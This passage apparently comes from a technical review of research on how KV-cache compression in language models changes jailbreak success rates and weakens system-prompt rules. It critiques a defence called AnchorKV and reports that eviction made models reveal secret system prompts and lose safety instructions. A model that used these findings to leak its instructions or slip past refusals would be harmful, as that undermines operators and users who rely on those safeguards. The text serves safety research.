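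The penalty doesn't follow from the diagnosis. If models comply because the harmful words are missing, the remedy would be to keep those words, but AnchorKV deletes more of them. It probably works as SnapKV's accidental protection did, by hiding the request from the model. The 13% is also well below the 29.9% that Llama reached with a full cache and jailbreaks from Mistral-NeMo, so AnchorKV does more than restore the original refusals. This test would count stock safety text as a refusal even if the text had nothing to do with the question.

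The exemption also means the penalty couldn't change which tokens FastKV keeps at 25% retention. Apart from the most recent tokens, FastKV keeps at most the top 25% by importance, all of which fall within the exempt 30%, and the penalty only lowers the scores of other tokens. Since ASR did change, the tests with the penalty must have used a higher retention rate, a smaller exemption or a different rule.

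### Safety instructions that disappear

Eviction can also delete the operator's rules. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B system prompts with two instructions, one to keep the prompt secret and another such as how to begin each answer. They compressed only the system prompt, with five eviction methods.

When the secrecy rule came first, the models kept following the other instruction but increasingly revealed it when asked. Most of the methods deleted far more of the secrecy rule than of the other instruction. At very high compression the leaks declined again, because too little of the text was left to reveal. Deleting an equal share of each instruction or protecting chosen words of the secrecy rule reduced the leaks but made the models slightly less obedient.

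A system prompt can carry safety rules as well as secrets, though refusing a harmful request is different from keeping a secret. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a system prompt with safety rules prevented nearly all of Mistral-7B's flips with a 4-bit cache. An operator who combined quantization with eviction could lose that protection.

### Rounding in the same experiments

In this section, only the KVQuant results of Ma and colleagues directly concern rounding. Across all their jailbreaks and models, ASR rose by at most 6 points (three of 50 requests) with a 4-bit cache and 8 points (four requests) with an 8-bit cache. Rounding also left LLaMA-2's ASR at 0% in the test where merging raised it to 34%. The failure that Ma and colleagues traced to piled-up values therefore comes from merging, and refusal-evidence dilution can't happen in the same way in a cache that keeps every token.

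Qwen2.5-7B's low ASR with a 4-bit cache is weak evidence that the model is safe. ASR fell from 92% to 6% on coded requests and from 78% to 0% on rewritten ones, which Ma and colleagues describe as near-perfect resilience. But Xu and colleagues found that the same model could no longer predict ordinary text with a 4-bit cache, and a broken model would also have a low ASR. KVQuant handles outliers differently, so it may have done less damage to the model.

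These experiments also can't show how many ordinary refusals quantization removes, because every request was wrapped in a jailbreak and the full-cache models already answered up to 92% of them, which leaves few refusals to lose. Ma and colleagues didn't quantize the weights either, so their data can't be used to compare cache quantization with weight quantization.
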